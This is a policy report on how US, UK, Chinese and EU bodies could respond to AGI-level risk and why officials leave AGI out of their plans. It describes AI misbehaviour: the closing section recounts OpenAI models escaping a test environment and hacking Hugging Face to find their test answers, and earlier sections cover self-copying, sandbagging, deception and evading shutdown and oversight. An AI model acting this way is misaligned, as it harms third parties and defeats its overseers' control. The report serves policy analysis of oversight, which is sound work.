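The AI Action Plan assigned much of its technical work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The renaming order later changed the centre's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities, mostly through voluntary agreements with their developers.

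CAISI was in a poor position in November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former government officials said that staff at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

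The centre's budget is $10 million a year. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year with salary, equipment and overheads, that pays for about 33 people and no large purchases of computing. They would have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, foreign models and loss of control. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Critics of the reporting arrangement fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others argue that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell while the centre publishes nothing. Secret warnings can still reach the president, but hospitals and power companies can't use them to decide whether to disconnect an AI agent.

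Money would not solve everything. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, says there is no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world, even for a task like booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake made earlier. Detecting that an agent is hiding something from its operators would be harder. CAISI could work on such methods, but it would need more researchers, a long-term director and the freedom to publish.

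### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under a memorandum dated 13 October. National Law Review lists its six functions:

1. Organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.
2. Stop investigations in different offices from getting in each other's way.
3. Recommend enforcement priorities that protect public safety and prevent misuse.
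4. Act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force.
5. Take over the work of the AI task force that the attorney general announced in January 2026, and coordinate the department's civil lawsuits on AI.
6. Write guidance on prosecutions and compliance, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Prosecutors should notify the task force, at its request, when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval. The attorney general chose two senior officials as co-chairs, and the members include the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division.

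Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department can obtain subpoenas and search warrants. In 2021, the FBI used a court order to remove hackers' software from private servers across the country. Officials would need to do something similar if a model copied itself to machines that its developer could not reach.

The memorandum, however, directs the task force to address misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law, such as a gang that uses a stolen model for fraud. Like Order 14409, it barely addresses a model that attacks someone without instructions. The task force also takes over lawsuits against state AI laws, and its advice on legislation must avoid burdens on industry. If the department's investigations revealed a gap in the law, it might therefore be slow to propose filling it.

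### Two bills and a new Congress

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House, announced a far stronger bill on 23 September. According to an Associated Press summary carried by Boston 25 News, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

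The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. As worded in the summary, the first criterion is as vague as the Saudi and South Korean definitions of AGI. A chess program would qualify if exceeding people at one task were enough, while a very dangerous model with one weak area could escape the ban if the system had to beat the best people at everything.

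The second half concerns the danger, which is a better basis for a law, but nobody can test for it directly. Inspectors would have to infer the dangerous ability from smaller ones, such as hacking, deception and self-copying, and argue about how much of each is enough. The new department could set those thresholds. Without them, a court would struggle to decide whether a developer had broken the law.

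The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is more modest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises reports that Trahan was rewriting it in November and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and override only weaker state laws.

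That duty would count as preparation under the stricter rule because it is tied directly to automated AI research. It could also let the government check claims that companies now assess themselves, such as OpenAI's claim about its "research intern". The drafters would need to choose what companies measure. How long AI systems work on research without a person's decision, or how quickly new models improve as a result, would be more useful to measure than the share of code that AI writes.

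If an audit found that AI was improving itself faster than people could check the results, somebody would need the power to slow it down. The reported changes cover disclosure but don't include that power. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has proposed giving government the authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. Combining that authority with disclosure would be stronger than either alone, provided that "deployment" included use inside the company that developed the model.

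Neither bill had become law by the start of December. The elections on 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. If the old Congress doesn't pass the bills before then, they will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The new majorities help, but they are too small to override a Trump veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which leaves Democrats 31 and 11 votes short. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so even one that Trump would sign needs at least four senators from outside the Democratic caucus. Some Democrats would probably not support the Sanders–Casar bill. The FRONTIER Act is more likely to pass, particularly if Obernolte returns to it, but Trump has resisted new rules.

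Competition between committees may also delay action in Congress. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen representatives from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. It would use its members' contacts to assess the cause and then inform Congress. This could help lawmakers understand an incident, but a caucus can't order a company to do anything.

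California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further than the federal bodies do. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Fines are limited to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company raising tens of billions, and the law does not give the state power to shut down a model.

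### Britain's AI Security Institute

The Associated Press reports that the American centre has one-eighth the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which would put the institute's budget at about $80 million a year. The difference is striking because Britain has no company to match the American leaders. The institute is part of DSIT and has no statute of its own, although ministers promised one in their reply to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. It relies on developers' permission to test leading models before and after release.

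The UK's AI Security Institute works directly on loss of control. Its 2025 paper RepliBench breaks self-copying into parts that can be tested safely. To spread without help, a model would have to obtain money or computing power, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), install them on another machine and keep running there. The best model at the time had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 of the groups in their hardest versions.

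The institute's later Frontier AI Trends Report says that success on such evaluations rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tests used simplified environments, and a model that passes each one separately may still fail to combine the steps against a real company's defences. But testing the steps separately gives officials a list of abilities they can observe as models get closer to a dangerous combination. They could, for example, set a trigger for when a model succeeds at the hardest version of every group of tests.

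The institute also funds outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control through its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. Its own researchers test whether models can hide their abilities during an evaluation, and develop methods for supervising models that might be trying to evade oversight.

This is the best example so far of a government preparing for AGI-level risks without a strategy for AGI. Of the five tests, the institute would clearly pass the one on resources but fail the one on response, since it can't compel a developer to provide a model, delay a release or act on a bad result. A company whose model did alarmingly well at copying itself could carry on regardless, though it might choose not to, because the institute's opinion carries weight and ministers would hear of the result.

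Ministers have a broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage and existing law isn't enough. They could conceivably use it to disconnect a British data centre. The act was written for floods, attacks and failures of supply, so officials would have to adapt it during the emergency unless they had drafted regulations beforehand.

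### China's framework and emergency plan

Chinese safety documents discuss loss of control more openly than the economic plans do. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee and the state computer emergency team published in September 2025, covers the possibility that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The first edition raised this possibility a year earlier, and the new one made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

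The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. It matters mainly because Chinese regulators and standards bodies often turn such documents into detailed technical standards. For example, a standard for detecting when an AI system copies itself would be useful to companies in any country.

The national emergency plan has higher standing because the party leadership and the State Council issued the current version in February 2025. It adds AI safety to a system in which agencies monitor risks, issue warnings and divide responsibilities for disasters, epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives China a chain of command, which is often the slowest thing to create in an emergency. The plan sets no capability threshold and gives no instructions for a model that resists shutdown, so it isn't a plan for AGI.

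China's regulators can also order companies to suspend a generative AI service under rules that took effect in August 2023. The rules set content and security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public, but exempt research that isn't offered to the public in mainland China. On paper, then, regulators can act only after the stage at which AI might start to improve itself.

Chinese officials probably don't depend on written legal powers. Regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale in 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, and Alibaba or DeepSeek would be unlikely to defy a similar order. The Chinese government may therefore be better able to stop a dangerous training run than any other government covered here. But it would have to know about the danger, and a company that expected such an order would have a reason not to report it.

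### What the European code requires

The European Union comes closest to a working legal response. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out how companies can comply.

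Every signatory to the safety chapter must examine four risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists several possible sources of this risk, including deception, self-copying, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI by itself. This requirement would easily satisfy the stricter rule for preparation.

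A signatory has to do roughly the following:

1. Define levels of risk, based where possible on measurable abilities, and state which levels it would accept.
2. Estimate when its models will pass the highest level that they have reached so far.
3. Test its models, usually with outside evaluators involved, and add safeguards that leave a margin for error.
4. Hold back, restrict or withdraw a model if the risk is unacceptable.
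5. Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before selling it.

Companies must also report an incident within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days if there has been a serious security breach, which can include a model copying out its own weights.

These steps provide dates, triggers and responses, but the companies set the triggers themselves. A developer that wanted to avoid a response could set its trigger just above what it expected to build next. The AI Office can challenge that choice, but whether it does will depend on having staff with enough expertise to argue with a leading laboratory about its own technology.

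Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the act's duties apply to every developer that sells a covered model in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require a company to restrict or recall one. It can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December it had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how it would use them in a serious dispute with an American company.

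The biggest gap again concerns unreleased models, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the code should assess risks during development too, but if a company trained a model only for its own research, the AI Office could find it hard to prove that the act applied. Europe also could not recall a model from computers in Texas. Its main leverage is access to European customers, which might matter less to a company that thought it was months away from superintelligence.

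### The US–China dialogue

A regulator in one country can do little about a model running in another, so agreements between governments would matter in a serious incident. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House set a November deadline for the next meeting (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

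United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, counts the September talks, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as the first round. It reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. Whether officials met that day is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi's conversation about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November partly met the deadline, but it did not replace a working session on how the channel operates.

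The proposed agenda was relevant to AGI. Bessent had suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he added pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the arrangement was more general.

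The one specific result of the leaders' meeting was an agreement that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI always to remain under human control. The agreement goes further than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would not prevent every kind of loss of control, because an officer can approve an attack based on AI analysis he has no time to check.

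The incident channel has the most obvious use. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network during a test, much as OpenAI's did with websites elsewhere, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the United States and retaliate. A quick message from Washington with technical evidence could prevent that, if the recipient believed it.

Neither government has announced who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen afterwards. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Whether the channel works would depend on these details. A company might take days to realise that its model had escaped, and officials would then have to choose between sending an uncertain warning and waiting for proof. The choice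 would be easier if both governments agreed to send early warnings without admitting fault.

### Who could act on an AGI-level risk

The table compares the bodies and rules by what they could do in December 2026.

| Body or rule | Legal basis | Money | Power over developers | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI futures committee | Act of Congress | Pentagon's ordinary funds | None directly | Report due in January 2027 |
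| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential charter | None announced | None of its own | Risk report commissioned |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | None announced | None | Working group |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department office | $10 million a year | None | Publications stopped |
| Justice Department task force | Department memorandum | None announced | Department can investigate and prosecute crimes | Memorandum and announcement |
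| AI Security Institute | Office within DSIT | About $80 million a year | None | Tests, methods and grants |
| China's framework and emergency plan | Guidance; party and state plan | None announced | None directly; regulators can suspend public services | Risk list and chain of command |
| EU AI Act and code | Law, with a voluntary code | Commission's budget | Information, restrictions, recall and fines | Enforcement since August 2026 |
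| US–China dialogue | Agreement between leaders | None announced | None | September talks; channel agreed |

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. China's government can probably stop a domestic company faster, by combining law and party authority. The US Justice Department has strong tools, but it can use them only where it finds a crime or persuades a court. The other bodies can only advise, test or pass on warnings. The AI Security Institute is the most capable of these, and its advice could be more useful than a fine when a problem develops slowly.

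It is less clear how these laws and offices would work in a fast emergency. If an American developer found that an unreleased model had copied itself to rented servers in three countries, Californian law might require a report, depending on the harm. The FBI could ask a judge for permission to remove the copies in the United States, and European and Chinese police would need to act on the others at about the same time. An EU recall order would achieve nothing, because the company would no longer control the copies. The AI Security Institute might be best able to advise on how the model would respond to a shutdown attempt, but nobody has given it that role.

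The US president may well have enough power to intervene, if his lawyers could find the right statute in time. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry, to make companies report their safety tests, and emergency laws might allow stronger measures. The Super Intelligence Force could use its remaining weeks to settle which law applies, who gives the order and what evidence that person needs. It could do this under existing authorities, as its charter requires, without waiting for the new Congress.

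## How officials explain the absence of AGI from their plans

Several people who wrote or ran American AI policy have talked publicly about AGI since early 2025. Their accounts bear on five possible explanations for its absence from government plans: officials doubt that AGI is near, find the term too vague, fear public alarm or regulation, plan over too short a period, or keep the work secret. They all spoke before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and each had some interest in making his own work look good.

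### Doubt that AGI is near

Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's former special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in early 2025 that Biden's team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after Biden's term. He said the next administration would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and the economy. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan thinks transformative AI is likely before the end of the decade. Klein gave a timeline of two to three years. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that Klein was too certain.

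Buchanan's account is favorable to his own side, since it presents Biden's policies as groundwork and leaves the hard part to others. It is still credible evidence of what he believed, because he has kept trying to persuade journalists and policymakers of the same view. The government adopted a weaker version of that view, giving no year in the fact sheet for Biden's 2024 memorandum.

The best evidence of doubt comes from David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and one of the Action Plan's three signatories. In August 2025, the month after the plan came out, he argued in a post on X, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), that "Doomer narratives" had assumed a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and becomes a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were performing about equally well, companies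 kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes.

Sacks argues against the idea that one company will pull far ahead, but he gives no date for AGI. Five companies could keep overtaking one another and still all reach AGI within months of each other. His argument also describes the middle of 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting an automated research intern, and Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Neither claim proves that a take-off has started, but both weaken an argument that relied on the absence of any sign of one. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the government, and his conclusion suited the light regulation he was promoting.

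Dean Ball, who did most of the drafting, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in the autumn of 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 per cent or more. He thought a general superintelligence could come in five to ten years or a little longer, but he did not expect a fully automated AI researcher soon. He said models would shortly be able to write code and run many experiments, but pursuing one big idea for weeks or months was further off, and a shortage of computing power would slow everything. OpenAI's research intern fits that forecast rather well, because people still choose what it studies.

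Ball thought loss of control, in which a model turns against people, was unlikely but not impossible. He argued that an AI that wanted power would do better by creating economic value than by fighting, since the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. He also thought it would take decades to connect AI to enough physical systems for a violent takeover to work.

The second reason has held up less well than the first, because a model can do a lot of damage through computers alone, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But Ball's view would explain why the Action Plan gives reliability as the only reason for research on controlling AI. He told 80,000 Hours that unreliable models were already a serious problem for large businesses. At least for Ball, who drafted the plan, doubt about AGI therefore doesn't explain why the plan omits it, but doubt about loss of control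 probably explains part of the omission.

### Expecting AGI without planning for it

Ball is willing to bet on his view of the future in financial markets, but he won't recommend policies that affect many people when he is only 60 or 70 per cent confident of it. He argues that regulation is hard to undo and that the details matter. His example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. The rules need not change much if developers achieve it by giving a model a very large working memory, but the risks are quite different if the model rewrites itself as it learns. A law that assumed the wrong method could do harm.

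Ball makes an exception for well-defined threats. A powerful enough quantum computer would break today's encryption, so governments are right to adopt new encryption methods before such a computer exists. He counts biosecurity and cybersecurity as similar cases, and the Action Plan covers both.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a government that waits until a danger is visible may not have time to build what it needs. He also compared Ball to a doctor who would choose one treatment for himself but recommend another to a patient. Ball replied that he distrusts his own intuitions, and that everybody should. He has changed his mind quickly when the evidence changed. He opposed a California bill on frontier models in 2024 but supported its milder successor a year later, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model had convinced him that capabilities were about to improve fast.

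The rule is a reasonable argument against licensing AI developers based on a forecast, but a much weaker one against a contingency plan, which binds only the officials who would carry it out and does little harm if the forecast is wrong. Ball has since moved somewhat towards this view. In June 2026 he said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that the plan could have included more on what officials should do when "things will get scary", including how not to panic.

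### The vagueness of the term

Outsiders have argued for this explanation more clearly than officials have. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, praises the Action Plan for omitting AGI, because the term lacks a clear definition and matters mainly to people in the industry. But an article from AEI, another think tank, calls the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and raises the concern that this leaves the country exposed to machines that act against their creators' wishes.

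In these accounts, Buchanan, Sacks and Ball do not cite the vagueness of the term "AGI" as a reason for leaving it out of the plans. Ball has suggested using the term in law. He would apply rules on catastrophic risk to companies instead of individual models, and one version of the rules would cover any company that had spent more than a billion dollars on developing AGI in the past year or two. Lawyers would first have to define AGI development, but he evidently thinks they could.

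The drafters could also have described AGI without using the term. Ball now wishes the plan had been more explicit about "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff". The White House that signed the renaming order in September 2026 was also willing to use loose language. The term's vagueness may have made AGI easier to leave out of the plan, but that explanation remains conjecture.

### Fear of alarm and regulation

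Ball gave the most direct explanation in his June 2026 interview. He said the plan was fairly silent on AI governance partly because of a "tough Overton window" in the administration, meaning that his colleagues would take only a narrow range of ideas seriously. Washington as a whole did not yet expect AGI, so he was writing for two audiences, the officials of 2025 and the same people a few years later, who he hoped would reread the plan and understand it differently once they took AGI seriously.

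His example is the Pentagon's emergency access to commercial computing, which he says refers to the armed forces taking over the country's data centres and joining them together. He thinks few readers noticed because the wording was so mundane. His explanation makes the measure sound more dramatic, but he doesn't say what the emergency would be, so it still isn't a response to AGI, and an official in 2028 couldn't follow an instruction that the drafter only implied.

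Ball's account has some weaknesses as evidence. He gave it almost a year after the plan appeared, when more capable models had made foresight look impressive, and he was about to join OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy. He has also admitted to adapting his arguments to his audience. For example, in his early writing he defended open-source AI mainly as good for innovation, although he worried more that a few companies would gain too much power.

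However, he had said something very similar in the autumn of 2025, before he had these reasons to say it. He told 80,000 Hours that terms such as "rogue AI" provoke opposition, and cited the 2024 Californian bill, which angered many people by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. Opponents called the provision science fiction. He said lawmakers could avoid such language and still get most of what they wanted.

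The drafters left the term AGI out of the Action Plan, although the White House also had advice in favour of naming it. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that Ball rejoined after leaving government, gave the unprecedented nature of AGI as one of three reasons the plan was urgent.

Sacks's later remarks suggest that the range of acceptable ideas was narrow. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Two months later he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). An adviser who saw warnings about AI as an organised campaign would probably not have welcomed them in a document he signed. This is an inference, since neither report describes him discussing the drafting.

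Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and another signatory, testified about the plan to a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026. He asked for "regulatory clarity and certainty" and defended Trump's order against state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules favours big companies that can afford to comply. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), he also said that the administration continued to "push back against global AI governance" at the United Nations and elsewhere. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to concentrate on measurement science, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

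Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, complained that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". Her main example was deepfakes, and neither Roll Call's report nor Lima-Strong's summary of the key moments mentions AGI. The testimony is good evidence that the administration's priority was to prevent regulation, but it doesn't show that this was why the drafters left out AGI.

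This explanation has the most support of the five, because the main drafter gives a version of it himself. He describes alarm among officials and people in the technology industry. There is less evidence that in July 2025 the drafters worried about frightening the public, although the White House was certainly worried about public opinion when it renamed AI in September 2026.

### Short horizons and limited powers

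In an August 2025 Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said the plan relied on existing money and legal powers by design. His office could not give agencies orders, so the plan only recommends actions to them. He also said that the White House chief of staff looks about ten days ahead.

The plan was drafted quickly. Ball joined the White House in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk, and he told Statecraft that by late April the draft was already about three-quarters the same as the published version. He had done most of the research before he arrived. Agencies then spent two and a half months commenting, but each was asked to approve only the passages that concerned it, so nobody outside the White House had much opportunity to point out that the plan as a whole left out AGI.

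These limits explain why the plan proposes no licensing system or new agency. Ball adds that governance is ideally a job for Congress, and that the plan was meant to cover only what the executive branch could do alone. But the limits explain the absence of AGI much less well, because officials can name AGI, or list whom to call if a model escapes, without a new law or a larger budget.

The larger problem is that each group of officials could reasonably expect another to deal with AGI. Buchanan left it to the next administration, and Ball left governance to Congress. When Kratsios went to Congress, he gave few details of the law he wanted, except that it would override state rules.

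Ball also gives a reason to doubt that a better plan would have helped. He says that when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the government in 2026, cabinet-level officials improvised without checking what the Action Plan called for. He complains that the administration later imposed export controls on frontier models with 90 minutes' notice. He thinks lower-ranking officials had read the plan and were carrying it out well. A written response to AGI would help little if senior officials had never read it, so their staff would need to rehearse it with them.

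### Secret work

Some work on the plan is classified. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that agencies had completed 30 to 40 per cent of the plan in 11 months, and that seeing all of this progress would require a security clearance, especially for military uses of AI. He had left government ten months earlier, so his estimate is presumably second-hand. He gave the takeover of data centres as an example of a measure that could be under way in secret, but added that he was not saying anybody had implemented it.

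The tests for hacking ability under Trump's June 2026 order are also secret. Ball fears that intelligence officials will test models the public has never heard of against secret standards, and that a small group with little knowledge of AI will make worse decisions than an open debate would produce. His concern is how AI is governed, but the secret tests also show that some preparation for more capable models takes place out of public view.

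The known classified work does not show that a secret plan for AGI exists. It concerns military adoption of AI and hacking, and a government could do much of both without deciding what to do about a model that people cannot control. Secrecy is the hardest explanation to rule out because outsiders cannot tell whether a plan is secret or does not exist. But Congress's order for a Pentagon committee on AGI suggests that its members were not convinced that such planning was already under way.

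### Britain, the UAE and China

Explanations that hold in Washington may not hold elsewhere. In Britain, Matt Clifford's "asymmetric bet" on continued progress suggests that he did not leave AGI out of his plan because he doubted it would come. A simpler explanation is that he was commissioned to find ways of using AI for economic growth. The plan gives no reasons for the omission, and it is unclear whether he has given any elsewhere.

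It is also unclear why Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, left AGI out of his strategy. The strategy's remark about science fiction suggests doubt, or at least a fear of looking foolish, but it predates ChatGPT and is poor evidence of what he thinks now. A short horizon can't be the reason, since the strategy runs to 2031.

There is more evidence of doubt about AGI in China, where most influential policy advisers reportedly did not think in 2025 that it was imminent. The Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026 probably mentions AGI anyway.

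## What the gap means for risk planning

A government with no plan for AGI still has hospitals, a police force, software standards and unemployment insurance, and all of these could help in an AI emergency. How much the missing plan matters depends on the risk. AI makes some familiar dangers faster or cheaper, while other dangers have no precedent for officials to follow.

### How far ordinary measures go

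Ordinary measures cover cyberattacks better than they cover other AI risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that computer worms once caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and paying people to report flaws, all without restricting access to computers. The same work would limit the damage from an attack by a person, a weak model or an AGI. Ordinary plans mainly lack speed. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI's models took hours to carry out an attack on Hugging Face that would have taken a human hacker weeks. A hospital that updates its software once a month may be too slow to stop such an attack.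 Schools, power grids and small public agencies would need money, skilled help and early access to good defensive AI.

AI may also give a would-be bioterrorist better instructions, but that person still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene at those stages, for example through DNA screening, which the US AI Action Plan already includes. A plan for AGI would add regular tests of whether a model can make up for a novice's lack of skill, because if it can, preventing an attack would depend more on screening.

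Good computer security makes a model's weights harder to steal, but fixing a vulnerability afterwards doesn't undo a theft. Planners need to decide beforehand which models to protect from foreign intelligence services, and whom to warn if one is stolen. Kapoor and Narayanan think openly released models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If so, protecting the weights delays others by a few months at most, which is useful only if somebody strengthens defences in that time.

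Planning for loss of control overlaps with planning for ordinary accidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal in the same way. Backups, manual controls and spare capacity limit the harm from such accidents, and would help somewhat against an escaped model. But an escaped model, unlike a fault in a power grid, might try to return after engineers restore the system. A plan for loss of control would need a way to detect an escape that the developer has missed, and officials in several countries who could respond at the same time.

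Sudden mass job loss would strain support systems that work well in an ordinary recession. At 5 per cent unemployment, there are 19 people in work for each person without a job, but at 25 per cent there are only three. Retraining also works only if other jobs exist. Governments have yet to agree on a source of revenue that doesn't depend on wages, such as a tax on AI profits, and would need one in place before the jobs disappear. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that jobs will disappear this fast, because companies must first build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

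National AI strategies barely cover automated AI research. It may cause no outage and have no victim, so nothing would trigger an ordinary incident procedure. Officials would need a rule requiring companies to report their internal automated research, a way to measure that research, and the power to slow it down.

A decisive military lead gained through AI is hard to plan for. It could grow for months inside a few buildings, and defence ministries used to counting ships and missiles might not detect it. Hotlines between governments would help a little, but planners would also need intelligence on private laboratories and to agree on which actions by a rival they could not tolerate.

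For each risk, the table adds one event that a government could adopt as a trigger. These events are illustrations, and no government has adopted them.

| Risk | Cover from capability-neutral measures | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Mostly | A model breaks into a simulated hospital network without help |
| Biological misuse | Mostly | Novices with a model match trained staff at laboratory tasks |
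| Theft of model weights | Partly | A developer finds an unexplained copy of its weights |
| Loss of control | Partly | A model evades shutdown outside a test |
| Sudden job loss | Partly | Income from payroll taxes falls for six months while output grows |
| Automated AI research | Barely | A company's models improve twice as fast with no more researchers |
| Decisive military lead | Barely | A rival's armed forces take over its leading laboratory |

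### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a small but real test of whether any of these measures were ready. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly known case in which an AI system chose a target and attacked it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models escaped around 9 July, inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to their test, and attacked it between 11 and 13 July.

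Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. On 16 July it disclosed that an unknown but sophisticated agent was responsible, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July and announced it on the 21st. Axios, citing Reuters, reports that people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI.

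The visible official response was improvised. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman to request a briefing. TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* reported that members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their autonomous systems. OpenAI (2026) arranged for outsiders to examine the incident, including the security company CrowdStrike and the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research. Officials therefore depended heavily on what OpenAI and its chosen reviewers told them.

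There is no public sign that any existing plan guided the government. A year earlier, the AI Action Plan had recommended adding AI to federal incident playbooks, but these were mainly for agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is neither. Order 14409 was more relevant, but it gave officials until 1 August, after the attack, to build a voluntary scheme for models that are good at hacking. Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that the scheme covers models in use inside a company as well as those about to be released. They also think the incident was probably too minor to trigger the reporting duties in California, Illinois and New York.

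The FBI may have followed internal procedures that it has not published. Even so, the dates show a problem for most plans, because a plan that starts when the developer reports an escape would have started at least five days after this attack ended. Governments also need reports from victims and a quick way to ask every leading developer whether an unexplained attack came from one of its models.

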